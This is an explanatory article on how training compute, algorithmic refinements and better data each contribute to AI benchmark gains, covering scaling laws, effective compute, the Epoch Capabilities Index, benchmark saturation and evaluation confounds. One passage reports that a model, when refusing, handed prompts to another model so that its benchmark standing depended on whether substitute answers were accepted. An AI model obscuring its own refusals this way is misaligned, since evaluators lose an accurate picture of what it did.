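# How compute scaling and incremental algorithmic improvement jointly drive AI benchmark progress

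## How compute and algorithms together raise a benchmark score

AI models score higher on standard tests nearly every year, mostly for two reasons. Developers train models with more computation, and they keep improving their methods so that models gain more from each unit of computation. Knowing how much each contributes matters most for forecasting. Chips, electricity and money may all limit how fast computation can grow. If that growth slows, future scores will depend on how much improvements in methods were contributing and whether methods keep improving without it.

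### Benchmarks, training compute and scaling laws

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides it into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. One of the paper's examples is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, where a model's score is the share of digits it identifies correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, which leaves almost no room for measurable progress. An MNIST score measures only performance on those digits, and treating it as a sign of progress in computer vision as a whole requires further assumptions. The same is true of current language model benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice exam questions.

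Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a simple estimate. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to make its prediction. Working out how each parameter should then change costs about twice as much, another $4N$. Over $D$ training tokens this comes to

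$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this is a small part of the total for large models. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12})$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

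What the extra operations buy, in the first instance, is lower loss. For a language model the loss is a number that shrinks as the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep-learning theory, gives the basic form as

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

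The constant $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks slowly, as a power of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small transformers and fitted $L - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$. On that curve, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above $L_\infty$. Going from $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP lowers the loss from 4.16 to 3.73, and another factor of ten lowers it to 3.37. Steady progress therefore requires multiplying compute, because adding the same amount each year would bring smaller and smaller gains. The law is also only a fit to a range of training runs. The exponent can differ between ranges, and no theorem guarantees that the curve continues beyond the range it was fitted to.

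### Better methods within a fixed toolset

Compute can also go to waste. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a version of the scaling law that treats parameters and data separately:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $E$ is again the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for finite model size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade one penalty against the other. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so it was too large for its data. Chinchilla used the same compute budget with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The fitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Although the difference in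 loss is small, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Chinchilla changed the method but kept the compute the same, so it is a clean case of an algorithmic improvement, a change of method that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one method as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute.

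Comparisons over longer spans are harder to interpret because training data improves along with algorithms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. It took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU. Both data and algorithms improved in those five years, and we can't tell from the comparison alone how much each contributed. Epoch AI therefore prefers the term "software progress", which covers everything that lowers the compute needed for a given performance, including better data. Researchers disagree about whether better data should count as algorithmic progress. The yearly rates in the worked example below come from comparisons of published models, so they include at least some of the effect of better data.

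Researchers mostly quantify an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out this measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, and others have since used it for training methods too.

1. Train a model by the old method with compute $C$ and measure its performance.
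2. Do the same with the improvement, again with compute $C$, and measure the higher performance.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide: the gain is $C'/C$.

If the improved model does as well with $10^{22}$ FLOP as the old one would with $5 \times 10^{22}$, the gain is a factor of 5. Both models have to be well trained for their budgets, since a poorly trained baseline would make any new method look good. One can also start from the old model's performance and ask how much less compute the new method would need to match it. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often conflate these two numbers, although they can differ. They are sure to agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

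Most of the algorithmic improvements refine a stable set of basic methods: the transformer; gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the loss; pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text; and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some standard. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but Epoch AI remarks that the two do not look very different as algorithms.

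The refinements include changing where the network applies a normalisation step, which keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. In a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, Gundlach and colleagues found that applying this step before each block instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87. Rotary position encodings, a newer way of marking each token's position in the text, gave a gain of 1.44 over the original scheme. The optimiser AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each parameter, gave a gain of 1.67 over the plain version. Different schedules for shrinking the step size during training made less than a 5% difference.

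Replacing an architecture can yield a much larger gain than refining one. Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, especially a type called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, instead lets each position in the text draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this switch yielded a gain of about a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels, whereas none of the refinements above reached a factor of 2.

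### One year of effective compute

The simplest way to combine the two sources of progress is to multiply them. Effective compute is training compute times the compute-equivalent gain over some chosen reference method:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = G \times C.$$

A developer who uses $10^{24}$ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the reference methods effectively has $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of reference compute. On a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, methods that are $G$ times as efficient shift the whole line left by $\log G$.

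Getting from there to a benchmark score takes one more step. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a\,(\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})\big), \qquad \text{capability} = k \log C + b.$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0% to 100%, passing 50% where capability equals difficulty, and $a$ sets how steeply the score climbs. Better algorithms raise $b$. Since $k \log C + b$ equals $k \log(e^{b/k} C)$, raising $b$ has the same effect as multiplying compute, so the formula is the effective-compute model in other notation. The paper's average estimate of $k$ from three families of Llama models is 0.168, using natural logarithms.

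Now take a year in which training compute grows 4× and algorithms improve 3×. Both are round numbers close to published estimates. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1× a year for the compute of notable models, and Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8× a year. Effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12×. Multiples do not add up to a total that one could share out, but their logarithms do:

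$$\ln 12 = \ln 4 + \ln 3, \qquad 2.48 = 1.39 + 1.10 \text{ (rounded)}.$$

Compute's share is 1.39/2.48, or 56%, and the algorithms' share is 44%. The base of the logarithm makes no difference. Logarithms are also the natural choice here because capability, in the model above, rises in proportion to them. With $k = 0.168$ and a benchmark of slope $a = 1$, the year works out like this:

| What grows in the year | Effective compute | Log share | Score that began at 50% | Score that began at 90% |
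|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 4× | 56% | 55.8% | 91.9% |
| Algorithms only | 3× | 44% | 54.6% | 91.5% |
| Both | 12× | 100% | 60.3% | 93.2% |

The same year's progress can add ten points on one benchmark and three on another that is nearer its ceiling. Percentage points are therefore a poor unit for dividing credit between compute and algorithms, so the shares refer to effective compute.

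The shares also depend heavily on the inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts compute growth at about 5× a year for the most compute-intensive models and algorithmic efficiency gains at 2× to 6×. At the low end of that range, compute's share is 70%, and at the high end it is 47%. The round-number year only illustrates how the model works, so its 56% is not an empirical finding. The same split appears by coincidence in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of how fast people finish consulting, data and management tasks with AI help. That study estimated the time savings associated with larger training compute and attributed the rest to algorithms, although the rest also includes users getting better at using the tools.

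### What the division takes for granted

Three assumptions stand behind a statement like "56% compute, 44% algorithms".

1. The algorithmic gain is the same at every scale of compute. It may not be: in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower level that takes more compute to reach.
2. Compute and algorithms move independently, so that either could have stood still while the other made its full contribution. In practice they rise together, and Ho and colleagues (2025) note that the high correlation makes it hard to attribute improvements to one or the other.
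3. The score depends only on the product of the two. It can fail to when a method helps with some tasks much more than others: Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text was worth about 5× the training compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67× on mathematics benchmarks.

The product form is popular partly because it saves researchers from measuring the effect of algorithms separately. If capability depends only on the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability exactly as much as 1% more compute, so researchers can estimate the effect of compute from a scaling law and use the same figure for algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this step explicit and notes that the two effects can differ if algorithms improve faster at large scale than at small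 scale. The scaling law then identifies only the effect of compute.

Independence is probably the hardest of the three assumptions to defend, because compute and algorithms affect each other. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of those experiments have to be large. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but disappoint in big ones. Better methods also produce better models for the same money, and better models attract the revenue and investment that pay for more chips. If compute had not grown in the example year, the algorithms might well have improved by less than 3×, so the 44% is not an estimate of how much progress would have remained.

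## Putting benchmark scores on a scale that spans years

The S-shaped curve from the worked example shows why percentage points can't be compared with compute directly. For a benchmark of slope 1 the curve is

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\text{capability} - \text{difficulty}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A one-unit rise in a model's capability adds a different amount to its benchmark score depending on where the model starts. A model two units below the benchmark's difficulty goes from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points. A model level with the difficulty goes from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points. A model three units above the difficulty goes from 95% to 98%, a gain of only 3 points. With the average value of $k$ used above, 0.168, one unit corresponds to roughly 380 times the effective compute in all three cases. Measured in percentage points, the 380-fold increase in the third case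 would therefore seem to have achieved almost nothing.

Turning the formula around recovers capability from a score:

$$\text{capability} - \text{difficulty} = \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}.$$

This works well in the middle of a benchmark's range. Near either end, the result depends on a few questions, and models now reach the upper end quickly.

### How fast a benchmark fills up

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). GPT-5 Pro then scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version 2, on which GPT-5.5 scored about 75% (The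 Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). The last two scores below come from OpenAI's own results table, which the software company Vellum reproduced.

| Model | Model released | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | by July 2025 | about 5% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 1 |
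| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 75% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.8% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | 2 |

So the benchmark was useful for about fourteen months, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already calls it saturated. The top scores in the table also show why the inverted formula can't make a single benchmark informative near its ceiling. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, version 2 has 43 Tier 4 problems, and the main scores come from the 41 that are private. Astra's 97.6% means that it solved 40 of them, and Fable 5's 87.8% means that it solved 36. At slope 1, that four-problem difference amounts to 1.7 units of capability, compared with 1.0 between scores of 5% and 13%. The gap would have been 1.0 if Astra had missed one more problem and infinite if it had solved all 41.

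A benchmark also can't distinguish between models that are all too weak for it. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. A measure that spans years therefore has to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty.

### Stitching benchmarks together

Ho and colleagues built such a measure in their 2025 "Rosetta Stone" paper. They fitted the same S-shaped curve to many models and benchmarks at once, with one capability $C_m$ for each model $m$, and a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark $b$:

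$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

When a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a narrow range of capability, so the benchmark has a steep slope. Mixing easy and hard questions makes the slope shallower.

The data came from Epoch AI's own test runs and from outside sources such as developers' reports. The researchers dropped every model with three or fewer benchmark results, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A table of every model against every benchmark would have 6,802 cells, and about four fifths of them would be empty.

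Benchmarks of very different difficulty can be put on one scale if some models have scores on more than one of them. In Epoch AI's data, LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model from early 2023, solved 11% of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and GPT-4 solved 92%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. GSM8K is little help in measuring the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, since GPT-4 had already solved nearly all of it, and the competition problems would be little help in measuring the distance from LLaMA-7B to GPT-4. But GPT-4 has scores on both, which help to place all three models on one scale. Because those scores are near the top of one range and the bottom of the other, they connect the two tests only weakly, and the fit also relies on other models and benchmarks in between.

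The researchers started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then adjusted these values together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by choosing one benchmark as an anchor. They set the slope of WinoGrande, a commonsense test of which of two nouns fits a sentence, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) 2.65. Only the differences between these numbers are meaningful. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at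 2.16, is about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. This is probably the method's most valuable property for separating the effects of compute and algorithms, because if the fit assumed a relation between capability and compute, the estimated effects would partly reflect that assumption.

$R^2$ measures the share of the variation in actual scores that the model's predictions account for, with 1 as a perfect match. It averages 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is a fairly lenient test, because the model was fitted to these same scores.

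A harder test of the combined scale uses outside data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that METR had tested, and kept the rest for validation. The $R^2$ was 0.85. It was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone, a set of hard science questions, and the median over the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher $R^2$ than the combined scale, 0.97, but on only about ten models. On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles with every additional 0.19 units of capability.

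The method is weakest for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so nearly all their data lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. The method also uses average scores instead of individual questions. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, the method would count it twice.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index in late 2026

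The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit there equals roughly 24 index points. The scale has no maximum and is linear, so a 10-point gain should mean the same improvement from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. At the index's launch, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

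These are some of the values that Epoch AI used in an analysis of data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

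By mid-September, GPT-6 Astra led the index with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI noted in a 2025 newsletter that the index allows comparisons between frontier models and models with 100,000 times less training compute.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro score less than a point apart, but their intervals are six to seven points wide, so the scores give almost no basis for ranking one above the other. Scores also change whenever Epoch AI refits the model behind the index. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in an early version of the index and 147 in September 2026.

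Trends over several years are more reliable. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which also uses more compute each time they are used. A straight line fitted to the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives 165.8 for mid-September, almost exactly Astra's score.

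Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration in their earlier data, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although they dated it to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models. Their automatic test for accelerations is not very trustworthy by itself, because it reported one 38% of the time on simulated data that had none.

### What the single number hides

Researchers generally estimate algorithmic progress from published models by working out how much of the rise in capability can be explained by compute and crediting the rest to algorithms. Anything else that raises later models' scores without adding to their recorded training compute is therefore counted as algorithmic progress. A distortion that grows over the years looks the same as progress in these estimates, while one that affects old and new models equally does little harm.

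Specialisation is one possible explanation. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and in September 2026 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, higher than Astra despite its lower overall index. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025, when Claude models beat their predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, which also tests image understanding. Their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If developers shift their training effort in that direction, the index rises at constant compute. Part of the apparent improvement in methods would then be a change in what models are good at, perhaps at the expense of skills that few benchmarks measure.

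The way a test is run affects scores about as much as some model upgrades do. The Decoder, reporting on an Epoch AI study, describes one model whose GPQA Diamond score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the prompt and sampling settings. On a benchmark with slope 1, that difference is 0.34 units, equivalent at $k = 0.168$ to multiplying compute by more than 7. A steeper slope would make the factor smaller, but a formatting choice should not raise a model's score at all.

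Scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, can have larger effects, up to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified. The most extreme recent case is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in the standard setup without it. Scaffolds tend to improve from year to year, so comparing models by their best published scores mixes the effect of better scaffolds with that of better models. Whether that is an error depends on whether scaffolds count as algorithms, and anyone making the comparison should decide this deliberately.

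Even the rule for scoring refusals can change a model's ranking. When Claude Fable 5 refused a prompt, it sometimes passed the prompt to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators accepted the substitute answers, but dropped significantly when they counted refusals as failures.

Selective reporting seems to be a smaller problem, at least on GPQA Diamond. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% according to its developer and 84.8% in Epoch AI's own run, while Mistral Large scored 48.6% according to its developer and 51.3% in Epoch AI's run. Both differences are within the margin of error.

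Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after Epoch AI's corrections, while rankings stayed broadly the same. This affects the saturation table above. The Tier 4 score rose from 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro to about 75% for GPT-5.5, yet the two models score 158.6 and 158.7 on the index. The corrections to the test probably account for most of the Tier 4 increase. An analyst who joined the two versions into one series would find a huge gain in seven weeks, with no growth in compute to explain it, and would attribute it to algorithmic improvement.

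Uncorrected benchmark errors keep capable models from scoring 100%, which hides real progress. They can also distort comparisons between models. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed benchmarks can rank weaker models above better ones.

### Training aimed at the test

Training on the test task is harder to correct for. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named the practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer who knows that the field judges models by multiple-choice exams and word problems includes more material of that kind in the training data. This is different from leaking the test questions, and it isn't cheating. Newer models have been trained on more such material than older ones, and they score higher on MMLU and GSM8K at the same pretraining compute. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant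 examples before testing it, after which the newer models' advantage largely disappears.

That is a problem for any estimate by subtraction, because the whole advantage would have counted as algorithmic progress. Two models in the early index data fit this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B from 2024 and Meta's Llama 2-13B from 2023 have almost the same index, 104 and 105, but the newer model solves 66% of GSM8K and the older one 34%. General specialisation could also explain the difference. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of this kind of practice if developers target only a few of them, but not if they target most of the well-known ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models target benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

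ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected such results and built a version from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze, reports that Astra scored 39% on that version. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so familiarity may not explain the whole 61-point drop, but it would be surprising if familiarity had played no part.

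FrontierMath looks less affected by leaked answers. OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should have done better on those, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the hidden ones. With so few problems, this is only weak evidence against leakage.

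Such training does teach some real skills. A model that has practised word problems is better at them, and users may want that. But a gain on practised tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to everything else the index is supposed to represent.

### Pretraining loss as the other yardstick

Instead of using test questions, researchers can measure a model by its pretraining loss, which shows how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, and it gives a compute-equivalent gain almost directly. If a new method needed only $10^{17}$ FLOP to match the loss the old one reaches with $10^{18}$, its gain would be 10. Models that small would answer MMLU questions at about the rate of random guessing, so MMLU would show no difference between the methods.

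But models' losses are comparable only if the models predict the same text and either split it into the same tokens or have their losses converted to a common unit such as loss per byte. Developers seldom publish the information this requires, which rules out most comparisons between companies. Loss can also mislead when training data changes, because training on text that resembles the test text lowers it, just as training on practice questions raises a benchmark score.

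The larger problem is that loss measures only how well a model predicts text. The small difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher, for instance, did not indicate how far apart they would be on MMLU. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can make a model far better at mathematics or programming without lowering its loss on ordinary text, and may even raise that loss. A scale based on loss would therefore leave out much of the progress since the first reasoning models.

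Loss is the better measure for controlled pretraining experiments that hold the data and tokens constant. It picks up small gains and works at scales where a researcher can afford to train dozens of models. A benchmark index is needed to compare released models across years and companies, or to measure the effect of anything developers do after pretraining. Converting results from one measure to the other requires a fitted relation between loss and benchmark scores. That relation can shift when developers change their training data, so a tenfold gain measured by loss may not be a tenfold gain measured by benchmarks.

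## Deciding what counts as compute and what counts as an algorithmic improvement

The share of progress credited to algorithms depends heavily on which inputs an analyst counts as compute. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Early in 2026 nanochat, an open training program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how the factor of 600 might break down. The last column converts the suggested factors into shares on a logarithmic scale.

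| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. The other three are guesses chosen to give the correct product. Even if all four were exact, an analyst could correctly credit algorithms with 25% of the saving by counting only learning algorithms, or with 72% by counting everything except hardware.

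Byrnes uses the example to check a broader complaint, that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress measure different things, although all fall between 3× and 4× a year and so seem to confirm each other. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given performance falls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year for a mixture of improvements that includes running models more efficiently on their hardware. The third estimate, about 3×, is for the cost of using a model after training. Byrnes estimates that refinements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer add up to less than 10× between 2018 and 2026, or about 30% a year.

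That last number is uncertain because Byrnes relied on experiments with a handful of refinements, none later than mid-2023. One reply listed 15 techniques that those experiments left out, including a version of the Muon optimiser that, according to the reply, gives a factor of about 2 by itself. Byrnes initially estimated 3× to 5× and raised this to 10× after comments of this kind. The point about mismatched quantities holds whatever the right number is.

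Tuning software to the hardware is especially easy to count twice. Suppose a company's chips perform 60% of the operations they could in theory. The company buys more chips, the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work makes training 1.5× more efficient, but a count of operations performed already includes that gain. The published utilisation figures in the reply that mentioned Muon went from 30% on a single chip in 2019 to 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips in 2024. Most of this work has apparently gone into keeping utilisation from falling as clusters grew. It counts towards the algorithmic share only if the analyst measures compute in dollars or chip-hours rather than FLOP.

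### Better data

Adding training tokens raises $D$ in the formula $C \approx 6ND$, so it counts as compute. Replacing poor text with the same number of more useful tokens leaves $C$ unchanged, so any improvement counts as software progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which tokens can be more useful. They can be of higher quality, demonstrating the same skills better, or have wider coverage, adding skills that the old data lacked. For example, a step-by-step record of someone building a financial model adds coverage if the old data had only finished spreadsheets.

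The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, and Epoch AI considers this the best case for that position. Millidge sees few recent, purely algorithmic changes that could account for all the progress that compute doesn't explain. The main ones are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning, and both depend on the right datasets. Developers have also moved from training on barely filtered web pages to using heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. They pay a lot for data. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

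Millidge's clearest example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 and performs far better. The comparison is suggestive, but Qwen3's dataset is bigger as well as better, so compute accounts for part of the difference. Epoch AI accepts that data probably explains most software progress but isn't convinced that the estimates fit this explanation, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Data and algorithms can also depend on each other. Mathematics problems with checkable answers and a working method of reinforcement learning are each of little use without the other, so it makes no sense to ask which caused more of the gain.

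For pretraining, at least, researchers can train old model recipes on new data and new recipes on old data. A recipe is the architecture plus the optimiser, initial parameter values, learning-rate schedule and similar settings. An experiment published in September 2026 used one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and filters it with much more sophisticated methods.

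The experimenters trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, with the same tokenizer and context length throughout, and looked for the best model size at each budget. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by their scores on OLMES, a combination of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and not by loss. These were the compute-equivalent gains at $10^{19}$ FLOP, with ranges of one standard deviation:

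| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as the recipe (66% versus 34%). The raw ratio of the data factor to the recipe factor, 3.24, exaggerates the difference.

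The experimenters concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They had trained all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and a formula that simply adds a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variance in scores. The joint gain fits less well with independence. Separate factors of 12.0 and 3.7 should multiply to 44, and the measured total is about 15. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, since each of the 49 combinations had only one training run. If the shortfall is real, the credit depends on the order of counting. With data first, data gets its full 12× and the recipe adds only 1.25×, which is 8% of the total in logarithms. With the recipe first, it gets 3.7×, or 48%. (Both figures assume that the separate gains start from the 2019 combination.)

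The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that mixes web text with patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and program code, performed worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters attribute this to OLMES, whose questions are in ordinary English, so training on patents does little to raise a model's score. A coding benchmark would probably have ranked the corpora differently.

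Their main caveat is scale. The joint gain of 1.57× a year is well below the usual estimate of about 3×, and they expect some improvements to show their full value only in larger models or with longer texts. They also argue that compute efficiency is the wrong measure for much of the work on models. As developers add parameters, chips and longer texts, training runs become unstable or run out of memory. Many important inventions removed such obstacles, including mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, and FlashAttention, which computes the transformer's attention step with less memory traffic. These obstacles hardly arise at $10^{19}$ FLOP, so removing them barely improves compute efficiency measured at that scale.

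Data quality, on the other hand, may matter less at the frontier. A large model has more capacity to spare for bad text than a small one does, and strict filtering may leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Both effects would make the experiment overstate data's share for large models. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small-scale pretraining for easy questions, but much weaker evidence about GPT-5 or Claude.

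The source of better data may also change. So far developers have mostly got it from humans, by filtering the web or paying experts to write demonstrations. Forethought expects further gains to be harder once the data is as good as the best humans can produce. AI systems would then have to produce better examples themselves by thinking for longer than they normally do, so improving the data would depend partly on using more compute.

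### Distilled models and their teachers

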